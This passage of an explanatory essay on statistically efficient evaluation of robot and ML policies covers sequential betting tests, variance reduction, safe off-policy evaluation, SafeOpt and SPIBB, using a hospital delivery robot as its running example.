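The tester also has to choose ξ before seeing the next pair. Suppose each episode is a success or a failure, and both policies succeed half the time. Then only the new policy succeeds in a quarter of pairs. A tester who chose ξ afterwards could use ξ = 1 for those pairs and ξ = 0 for all others. The evidence would double in a quarter of pairs and never fall, so it would pass 20 after five doublings, which would take 20 pairs on average, even though neither policy is better. When the tester chooses ξ in advance, the same ξ also applies to pairs where only the old policy succeeds, and those pairs reduce the evidence.

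N-SCORE can use earlier pairs to choose ξ. It sorts their returns into a few bins, estimates how often each combination of bins occurs, and picks the ξ that would make the evidence grow fastest if those estimates were right. It still uses the exact returns to update the evidence. Bad estimates make the test slower but don't increase its error rate.

The paper misstates this guarantee. As printed, Theorem 1 limits the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. The proof instead limits the probability that the test declares the new policy better, given that it is no better. As with the safety guarantee, limiting this probability to 5% doesn't ensure that 95% of approved policies are better.

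### What the betting test costs for the delivery robot

For the hospital's robot, the standard deviation σ is 0.3 and the true gap Δ is 0.03. Since the test multiplies the evidence after each pair, it is easier to follow its logarithm, which grows per pair by about

ξΔ − ξ²(2σ² + Δ²)/2.

The first term is the gain from the gap, and the second is the loss from variation. The best bet is

ξ = Δ/(2σ² + Δ²) = 0.03/0.1809,

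or about 0.17. The logarithm then grows by roughly Δ²/(4σ²), or 0.0025 per pair. It has to reach ln 20, which is 3.00, so the test takes about 1,200 pairs on average. For small gaps, the general formula is

average number of pairs ≈ 4σ² ln(1/α)/Δ².

This expression contains the same σ²/Δ² as the formula for a fixed number of episodes, which gave 1,240 rounds per policy. Betting too much slows the logarithm's average growth. At ξ = 0.33, twice the best value, the gain and the loss cancel and the logarithm no longer grows on average.

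The number of pairs needed for a verdict also varies. If the logarithm behaves like a random walk, half of all tests finish within about 900 pairs, but one in five takes more than 1,700, so the hospital must be prepared to run about 1,730 to have 80% power. With that limit, tests average around 1,000 pairs. Compared with the fixed test, that is a fifth fewer, but an unlucky hospital runs 40% more. The lower bound proved by Kaufmann and colleagues, about 760 rounds per policy, still holds. These figures also assume the hospital knows the best ξ from the start, which it doesn't.

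Sequential testing saves much more when the true gap is larger than planned. Suppose the hospital plans for a gap of 0.03, but the true gap is 0.12. The test takes about 80 pairs on average with the best bet for a gap of 0.12 and about 170 with ξ = 0.17, while a fixed test would use all 1,240. The hospital can also run a second test that bets on the old policy. If the new policy is worse by 0.12, this test detects it after about 80 pairs, and far fewer patients get late deliveries.

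When the test stops early, the observed gap can be much larger than the true one. With ξ = 0.17, the evidence can reach 20 within 300 pairs only if the new policy's observed average is ahead by about 0.075 or more, which is two and a half times the true gap. About one test in 18 ends that early. As with significant results from small fixed samples, the hospital can trust the finding that the new policy is better more than the estimated size of the improvement.

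### Robot comparisons scored as success or failure

Snyder and colleagues developed an earlier test, STEP, for robots whose attempts count only as successes or failures. The tester first sets a maximum number of trials. For each number of trials up to that maximum, a computer works out which combinations of successes by the two policies are strong enough evidence to stop. It spreads the permitted error probability evenly across the trials.

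Because STEP uses the exact probabilities of successes and failures, its error rate can be almost as high as the permitted 5%. Betting tests usually have a lower error rate than the user allows, so they tend to need more trials. But they work for any score within a known range and don't need a maximum number of trials.

The table shows STEP's results on real robots. The researchers collected 50 trials per policy for the first two comparisons and 100 for the others, then checked when STEP would have stopped.

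| Comparison | Observed success rates | Trials per policy until a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late versions of one policy | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | none after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, the models Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | none after 100 |

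The ranges in the first two rows cover maximums of 50 to 500 trials. So a tester can set a generous maximum with little downside, and most of the 50 trials in these comparisons were unnecessary.

A fixed test could have been just as short if the researchers had known the success rates in advance. With 80% power, the sample-size formula gives about 15 trials per policy for the towel task and 8 for the spill task. STEP's advantage is that it adapts to the gap between the success rates without anyone having to guess it.

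The carrot comparisons needed far more data. As the trials accumulated, the gap between the two policies' running success rates repeatedly narrowed and widened, and the lead sometimes changed. Snyder and colleagues calculated that if the observed success rates were the true ones, even a test designed with both rates known in advance would need about 500 trials per policy for 80% power, about ten times as many as robotics researchers usually run. The lack of a decision after 100 trials therefore doesn't show that Octo and OpenVLA are equally good.

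STEP reduced the number of trials by up to 32% compared with earlier sequential tests. Much of this advantage came from a simulated cube-stacking task where one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. STEP needed 225 trials per policy on this task, while two earlier tests needed 329 and 417. On a task with success rates of 40% and 56%, one of the earlier tests needed slightly fewer trials than STEP (125 compared with 131).

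### Giving partial credit

N-SCORE accepts any score between 0 and 1, so a policy can get credit for partial progress. Snyder and colleagues applied it to data from a large study of robot arms, which compared policies trained on a single task with policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned. Before testing, the researchers had divided each task into equally weighted steps, which gave six to eight possible scores.

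The table gives the total number of trials across both policies for five simulated and five real tasks. If a test was inconclusive on a task, the total includes all of that task's trials.

| Method | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed batches | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

N-SCORE with partial credit saved 70% of the simulated trials and 43% of the real ones. It was still inconclusive after 200 trials per policy on one simulated task and after 50 on a real task with a bicycle rotor. Two more real tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, were undecided after 50 trials when scored only as success or failure, but were decided after 29 and 36 trials with partial credit.

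Most of the improvement seems to come from partial credit and early stopping, since another betting test, a sequential version of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's method, did about as well with the same scores. It needed 604 trials in simulation and 260 on the real tasks, where N-SCORE needed more.

N-SCORE had a clear advantage on a harder problem, in which a simulated cart balances a pendulum. Two standard learning algorithms produced policies with average returns of 848 and 927 out of 1,000, and returns varied widely. N-SCORE needed 267 pairs to tell the policies apart, while the older method needed 677. The study compared the same two algorithms on six other tasks, but the pendulum task accounted for about 95% of all the pairs N-SCORE saved. On one of the easiest tasks, both methods needed eight pairs.

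The percentages also depend on the size of the fixed batch, which Snyder and colleagues describe as arbitrary for the real tasks. With the same robot behaviour and the same test, N-SCORE would have saved about 34% of the real trials if the batches had been 40 trials per policy instead of 50. With batches of 100, it would have saved 61%, even if the bicycle task had remained undecided.

Partial credit helps for two reasons. For a given average, a score between 0 and 1 never varies more than a score that is always 0 or 1, and it usually varies less. The gap between the policies can also be wider. In RoboArena, a project that collects robot tests from many laboratories, the weakest of four policies was more than 30 points behind the strongest in average progress but only about 20 points behind in success rate on the same attempts. N-SCORE separated the two after about 18 trials when it used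 progress, while tests of success rates needed around 80.

The second reason is a problem if the user cares about success. Suppose a delivery has five steps, ending with handing over the medicine. Policy A always completes the first four steps but hands over the medicine only 40% of the time. Policy B hands it over 60% of the time and otherwise fails at the first step. Policy A averages a score of 0.88 and policy B averages 0.60. The test will quickly rank A above B, and more trials will only strengthen that result, even though B delivers the medicine more often. A safety problem such as bumping into a patient wouldn't affect either score unless the researchers had included it in the scoring.

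### Ranking several policies

A hospital with ten candidate policies has 45 pairs to compare. If it divides an error probability of 5% equally among them, each comparison gets about 0.11%, and the evidence has to reach 900 instead of 20. By the formula above, each comparison then takes 2.3 times as many pairs of rounds.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses N-SCORE for each comparison and reassigns the error probability as comparisons are settled. For example, with three policies and a total error probability of 10%, each of the three comparisons starts with 3.3%. When the test settles one comparison, the other two get 5% each. The last comparison gets the full 10%, so the evidence needed to settle it falls from 30 to 10.

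This reuse is safe because correct verdicts don't use up any of the permitted error. Until the first wrong verdict, every comparison that could produce an error is still in the pool, so their shares of the permitted error add up to at most the original 10%.

AnyRank also selects which policy to test next, and it can use a simulator's predictions to give easy comparisons a larger share at the start. Wrong predictions can slow the ranking but don't make it less reliable. In one experiment, the predictions had almost no correlation with the real results, and AnyRank needed about as many trials as it did without them. On a towel-folding task, good predictions only reduced the total from 204 trials to 195.

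On data from four RoboArena policies, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as an equal division of the error probability. The reduction was smaller in simulations. With up to 500 trials per policy, AnyRank needed 6% fewer trials for 5 policies and 2% fewer for 20, although with 20 it also settled slightly more comparisons. With up to 5,000 trials per policy, it fully ranked 10 policies after 3,259 trials, which was 37% fewer. For 20 policies, it used about 57,000 trials and still left 5 of the 190 pairs undecided.

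AnyRank reports ties when the data are insufficient. After 5,106 trials of seven RoboArena policies, it couldn't separate the best five, whose average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. RoboArena's own leaderboard method, which calculates a score for each policy from people's preferences between pairs of attempts, ranked all seven, but after 2,450 trials it had put some of the five in a different order. In another case, Badithela and colleagues mistakenly infer from AnyRank's disagreement with a competing ranking that the ranking has a 90% chance of being wrong, which is the same mistake as in N-SCORE's Theorem 1.

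### What independence requires

All these guarantees assume that the trials are independent and conditions stay the same. Suppose the hospital always runs the new policy in the morning and the old one in the afternoon, when the corridors are busier. The new policy will seem better even if the two are equally good, and the false evidence will grow with every pair. The researchers therefore randomised the order of the trials in the STEP experiments.

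The betting test remains valid under some changes in conditions. For example, if a broken lift delays both policies equally for a week, the expected difference between two equally good policies is still zero.

Snyder and colleagues also warn that running both policies in the same scene could raise the error rate, because the two returns may then be related. They suggest keeping only one policy's result from each scene, which halves the data. This precaution seems unnecessary for the betting test. The expected value of r₁ − r₀ doesn't depend on whether the two returns are related, and Ville's inequality only requires that this value is never positive when the new policy is no better. The warning does apply to STEP, which calculates its stopping rules for independent successes.

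The choice of scenes also limits how far a result generalizes. The towel comparison used five starting positions, each repeated ten times, so its result may not hold for other positions.

Badithela and colleagues checked the data from all 34 policies in their study for gradual changes, such as those caused by a bumped camera or worn parts, and found no significant evidence of them. This is weak reassurance for policies with only a few dozen trials because detecting a small change in performance takes as much data as detecting a small gap between policies.

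## Reducing the variance and what each method assumes

Even a sequential test needs around 1,000 rounds per policy to compare the hospital's two delivery policies, because the gap between them is small and returns vary widely. The gap is fixed, but the hospital can cancel some of the variation or add information from outside the test.

### The same conditions for both policies

Much of the variation in the robot's returns comes from blocked lifts and crowded corridors, not from the policy. If the hospital has a simulator, it can run both policies through the same simulated morning, with the same lifts blocked at the same times, and subtract one return from the other. A bad morning lowers both returns, so most of its effect cancels. Statisticians call this method common random numbers because both runs use the same random seed, which determines all the simulator's random events.

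If both returns have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Without pairing, the variance of the difference between the two policies' returns is 2σ². Pairing rounds whose returns have correlation ρ multiplies both this variance and the number of rounds needed by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.8 therefore reduces 1,240 rounds per policy to about 250, and it reduces the average number of pairs the betting test needs from about 1,200 to about 240.

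Pairing assumes very little. The tester calculates the standard error from the observed differences, so the test remains valid when the two policies' returns have a low correlation, though it needs more episodes. The correlation is low if the policies respond to different things. For example, a blocked lift delays a policy that relies on the lift but not one that takes the ramp. The correlation can also fall because policies that take different routes use up the simulator's random numbers in a different order, so the lift that was blocked for one may be free for the other. The programmer can prevent this by giving each source of randomness its own seed.

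An insulin pump trial can't pair episodes this way, because a patient can't repeat a day. The patient can instead try both settings on neighbouring days, in random order, which cancels the effect of a cold that lasts all week. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3, this reduces the number of days needed to detect a 2-point gap from about 350 per setting to about 240. But it assumes that one day's insulin doesn't affect the next day's score, and a large dose late in the evening can still be working after midnight. Similarly, the hospital could send out two robots on the same morning, as long as they don't interfere with each other.

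### The same questions for both models

Tests of language models are easy to pair, because both models can answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits a model's score on a question into its average score over many attempts and the random deviation of one attempt. Only the averages are correlated between models, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Miller expects a positive correlation even between unrelated models and therefore calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free".

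In his example, each model's average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correlation between the two models is 0.5. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to

1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12.

That is a reduction of one half. Miller gives one third, which also affects his estimate that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power. The corrected estimate is about 727.

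This example leaves out the randomness of single attempts. If each model answers each right-or-wrong question once, every score has a variance of 1/4, and pairing reduces the variance of the difference only from 1/2 to 5/12, or by 17%. Also averaging many answers to each question reduces it to 1/12. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds a similar benefit from adding averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where pairing alone gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points and pairing with averaging gives 1 to 2.

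For the same total number of answers, asking new questions reduces the variance more than repeating old ones. Repeating questions makes sense when the developer has no new ones left.

Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature as an easier way to get the same benefit. In an example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero turns average scores that were spread evenly between 0 and 1 into scores of exactly 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which cancels the whole benefit. Changing the temperature also means the developer is testing a different policy.

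The number of independent questions also matters. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real data, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation software produces standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

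### A simulator and a few real trials

A simulator can also help with the real robot, even if its predictions are biased. Suppose the hospital runs the new policy for n real rounds and simulates each of them under the same conditions. It also simulates thousands of other rounds, so it knows the average simulated return, m, almost exactly. If the n rounds have simulated returns that average more than m, they were probably easier than usual, and the hospital should adjust the real average downwards. The adjusted estimate is

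Ȳ − c(F̄ − m),

where Ȳ and F̄ are the average real and simulated returns over the n rounds, and c is a number the hospital chooses. F̄ − m averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed c, however optimistic the simulator is. F is called a control variate.

If the real and simulated returns have standard deviations σ_Y and σ_F and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2cρσ_Yσ_F + c²σ_F²)/n.

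The variance is smallest when c = ρσ_Y/σ_F, where it equals σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. Using the simulator therefore removes a fraction ρ² of the variance, so a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%.

The table shows how many rounds the delivery robot needs. For pairing, ρ is the correlation between the two policies' returns. For the simulator, ρ is the correlation between real and simulated returns, and the hospital already knows the old policy's expected return.

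| Correlation | Rounds per policy, with pairing | Real rounds with the new policy, with a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,240 | 620 |
| 0.3 | 870 | 560 |
| 0.6 | 490 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 220 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 60 |

With c = 1, the estimate is the simulated average plus the simulator's average error on the real rounds. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few measurements with many predictions. Doubly robust estimators correct a learned model in a similar way. Setting c = 1 is simpler because the hospital doesn't have to estimate c, but it can increase the variance. If both standard deviations equal σ, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, which is lower than the plain average's only if ρ is above 0.5.

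In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used prediction-powered inference to estimate how well a robot arm policy trained to put a tomato on a plate would handle other objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from a photograph, and scored the arm's attempts from 0 to 1 in reality and in simulation. They then used the betting method to compute 90% confidence intervals from 60 real objects and up to 700 additional simulated ones.

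The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. The simulations narrowed the average interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting the same width from real trials alone would have taken over a third more of them, so the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. This is well below the 52% reduction expected from the squared correlation, ρ². One reason is that the difference between a real and a simulated score can range from −1 to 1, and a distribution-free interval has to allow for this wider range.

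A more general robot model, π₀, gave a correlation of 0.59 and a saving of over 20% when objects could start in any of four positions. When Badithela and colleagues left out the fourth position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The fourth position was harder than the others in both reality and simulation, which apparently produced most of the correlation. Among the three easier positions, the simulation results didn't predict which attempts would fail. Running more simulations doesn't help, because the width of the interval then depends on the error between simulation and reality, which the tester can measure only in real trials.

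Testers can raise the correlation between simulated and real results without running more real trials. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and in the real trials, and replaced each simulation with an average over 20 slightly different starting positions. But real attempts from the same starting position can still end differently, and no simulator can predict that part of the variation.

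The guarantee holds at any sample size if the tester picks the real objects at random from the objects that are also simulated. In this experiment, the additional objects came from an online collection instead, because nobody has thousands of real objects with matching 3D models. If the additional objects were easier to grasp and so scored 0.05 higher in simulation, the estimate would be almost 0.05 too high, while the interval extends only about 0.08 in each direction.

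Other researchers developed a control-variate method at about the same time, which estimates c and the variance from the same few trials. When Badithela and colleagues used a second simulator in place of reality, the method's intervals seemed to contain the true value less often as the number of simulations grew. The intervals looked precise, but the variance estimate used to compute them can be too low in small samples.

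### Choosing which data to collect

The tester can also choose the real trials instead of drawing them at random. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to decide which camera angle, table height and object position to try next, with a budget of 100 real trials. This works if performance in one condition helps predict performance in similar ones.

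For a policy that makes random choices, running a different, well-chosen policy and reweighting the results usually gives a better estimate of expected return than running the policy itself. Suppose a new delivery policy takes the lift on 90% of trips, which saves 1 minute, and a shortcut through a ward on 10%, which saves 11 minutes. The average saving is 2 minutes, but single trips vary with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Now suppose the robot takes the shortcut on 55% of trips during the test, and the hospital corrects for this with importance weights. A lift trip counts as 1 × 0.9/0.45 = 2 minutes and a shortcut as 11 × 0.1/0.55 = 2 minutes. Since every weighted trip equals the true average, a single trip is enough to measure it.

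To find these percentages, the hospital had to already know what each route saves. In practice, it would estimate these savings from old records. Errors in the records make the final estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the weights depend only on probabilities that the hospital sets itself.

The test also sends the robot through the ward five and a half times as often as the new policy would, which is a problem if the robot bumps into patients on that shortcut. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) therefore looks for the data-collecting policy that gives the lowest variance among those whose expected safety cost is at most (1 + ε) times that of the policy being tested. The paper derives this policy backwards from the last decision of an episode to the first, and proves that the exact solution never gives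 a higher variance than running the tested policy itself.

If all the harm comes from the shortcut and ε is 0, the robot can't take the shortcut more than 10% of the time, so the whole gain is lost. The method helps when the most informative actions aren't the harmful ones.

Chen and colleagues tested it with ε = 0 on a grid-world task and five simulated robots. They measured how much safety cost each method accumulated before it was as accurate as 1,000 ordinary episodes, which accumulated 1,000 units of that cost.

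| Task | With the safety constraint | Best earlier method, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 746 | 1,136 |
| Walker | 694 | 1,031 |
| Double pendulum | 681 | 1,014 |
| Hopper | 552 | 824 |
| Pendulum | 425 | 615 |

The saving in cost ranges from 25.4% to 57.5%. On the grid-world task, the cost fell by 57.5% but the number of episodes fell by only about half, because each episode cost about 15% less. In three of the five tasks, the earlier method did more harm than simply running the policy.

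The limit is relative to the tested policy, so a dangerous policy allows equally dangerous data collection. Chen and colleagues chose a relative limit because an absolute one may be impossible to meet. The method also needs enough old data to estimate costs, and they recommend running the tested policy itself when there is too little.

### Learning from similar settings

A hospital looking for the best speed for its robot doesn't have to test every speed separately, because a round at 0.5 m/s is also informative about 0.55 m/s. SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) uses this similarity to search for better settings without testing unsafe ones. It assumes that the scores follow a Gaussian process, meaning that the scores at any group of settings are jointly normally distributed, and *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) treats them the same way. The closer two settings are, the more strongly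 their scores are correlated.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes how the search works for the controller of a small drone:

1. The user provides at least one setting known to be safe.
2. The program computes a confidence interval for the score at every setting. A setting counts as safe if the whole interval lies above the safety threshold.
3. Among the safe settings, the program picks out those that might be the best, and those whose test could show that further settings are safe.
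4. It tests the one with the widest interval, updates all the intervals, and repeats.

For the robot, suppose that the safety score is the margin above the threshold, on a scale where margins are typically about 1 in size. Before any test, the program predicts a margin of 0 at every speed, with a standard deviation of 1. It assumes that the correlation between the margins at two speeds d apart is

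k = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ, the length scale, describes how slowly the margin changes with speed. The robot has driven at 0.5 m/s for so long that the hospital knows its margin there, which is 1. At another speed, the predicted margin is k, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²). If the program allows for an error of two standard deviations, a speed counts as safe when

k − 2√(1 − k²) ≥ 0.

This is true when k is at least 0.894, which means the speed is within 0.47ℓ of the known one. For ℓ = 0.5 m/s, the program classifies speeds of up to 0.74 m/s as safe without testing them. If it tests 0.74 m/s and the margin is still large, the safe region grows again.

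Suppose the robot can stop in time for a patient at up to 0.6 m/s but not above. The margin then drops sharply, and a realistic ℓ would be closer to 0.1 m/s, which would extend the safe region only to 0.55 m/s. With ℓ = 0.5, the program will soon test 0.74 m/s and may hit someone. It has calculated every interval correctly, but the intervals are valid only if the margin follows the smooth curve that the program assumed.

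The user can widen all the intervals, for example to four standard deviations instead of two. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) describes this multiplier, β, as a way to set how much risk the search takes. In the example, using four standard deviations reduces the extension from 0.47ℓ to 0.25ℓ. With ℓ = 0.5, the program would still classify 0.62 m/s as safe.

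SafeOpt also has a narrower purpose than most reinforcement learning methods. According to *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), it covers problems where one decision doesn't change the situation for the next, which allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees. Because the safe region grows outwards from known settings, SafeOpt may never find a better setting on the far side of an unsafe range.

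### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Many errors in learning from old records come from actions that the old policy rarely took. Suppose the robot passed a junction 500 times and took the lift 300 times, the ramp 195 times and a service corridor 5 times. If 60% of corridor trips are on time in the long run, there is an 8% chance that all five were. Among a hundred such junctions, about eight will have a corridor with a perfect record. A program that picks the action with the best record will send the robot down those corridors every time.

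*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that prevents this. The program counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to whichever of the other actions looks best in a model built from the data. With N = 20, the corridor keeps its 1%, and the other 99% goes to either the lift or the ramp. A variant lets the program reduce the probability of a rare action that looks bad, but never increase it. It usually did better in experiments but has no proof of safety.

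The guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the old one's, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − (estimated improvement).

V is the largest possible return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the factor by which each step reduces the value of later rewards. Unlike the amount of data importance sampling needs, ζ doesn't grow exponentially with the number of decisions. But the formula assumes that the states contain everything that affects what happens next.

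In the main experiment, a program had to cross a grid of 25 cells, where the old policy's expected return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets and measured the average return of the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced a terrible one. Even in the worst 1%, SPIBB did at least as well as the old policy, except with a low N and only 10 episodes, when it did slightly worse.

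The formula explains little of this success, because for N = 10 and δ = 0.05 it gives a ζ of about 180 on a task where no return exceeds 1. The evidence that SPIBB is safe with such small thresholds comes from experiments like this one.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) improves the formula. The original contains the factor 2^S because an action might lead to any of the S states. For the proof only, the paper replaces each such step with a chain of steps that have two possible outcomes each, which changes 2SA × 2^S to 8S²A². For 100 states, 4 actions and a permitted loss of 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million records of each action in each state. The paper's best version still requires over 10 million, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible. When they used their formula to lower the threshold on the grid task with the same ζ, the program began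 to improve on the old policy with about half as much data.

Other work relaxes the strict threshold or adds knowledge about the environment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) allows small changes even where data are thin, but according to Wienhöft and colleagues, its guarantee relies on an assumption that rarely holds. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the counts of actions that share the same unknown probabilities. If the hospital has ten identical lifts and five records of each, the program can treat them as 50 records of one lift. They report that pooling, together with two methods for discarding hopeless actions in advance, reduces the data needed by several orders of magnitude. Pooling requires the user to know which probabilities are the same.

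The old policy's probabilities are easier to get. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the program can estimate them from the data if nobody recorded them.

SPIBB misses improvements that require unfamiliar actions. Even if the service corridor is the fastest route, the robot has to pass the junction about 2,000 times before the corridor reaches 20 records, and if the old policy never uses it, SPIBB will never recommend it. This caution limits improvement most when the old policy is bad. On randomly generated tasks with a poor old policy, Laroche and colleagues found that ordinary learning was safe and improved faster on small data sets. With a very good old policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe.

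### Checking the assumptions

All these methods need fewer episodes because the user adds an assumption, which is hard to test with little data. Suppose the hospital simulates 20 real rounds and finds a correlation of 0.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82, so the simulator may remove anywhere from 5% to 68% of the variance. For the ten lifts, suppose that one fails on 30% of trips and the others on 10%. In five trips, the bad lift has about a 50% chance of failing at most once, which wouldn't look unusual. The hospital would need more records to notice the difference, and if it had them, it wouldn't need to pool the lifts' data.

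The consequences of a wrong assumption differ, however. If the correlation is lower than expected, the hospital needs more rounds, but a correct paired test keeps its error rate. If the lifts aren't identical or the safety score isn't smooth, the guarantee is false. Smoothness is especially hard to check because the program relies on it at speeds the robot has never driven. Rounds at 0.5 m/s would look the same whether or not the margin drops at 0.6 m/s.

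One reply is that the user often has good reasons for an assumption from outside the test data. A simulator with the same seed produces the same blocked lifts because its programmer wrote it that way. Maintenance records covering thousands of trips may show that the ten lifts fail equally often. The robot's stopping distance is its speed times its reaction time, plus its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, so an engineer can calculate how quickly the distance grows with speed. Ignoring such knowledge would waste months of testing and expose more patients to the worse policy.

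I find this reply convincing for the seeds and, with good records, for the lifts. For the speed, mechanics supports only part of the assumption. The stopping-distance formula is smooth, but the reaction time depends on software. A camera that detects people reliably at 0.5 m/s may miss them in blurred images at 0.7 m/s.

A tester can also check the whole procedure on a comparison with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds is a false positive. A hospital could do the same by comparing the old policy with itself thousands of times in a simulator. Too many false positives would show that the standard error is too small, as with DROP's grouped questions. This check would miss a sudden drop in safety at 0.6 m/s because the old policy never drives that fast.
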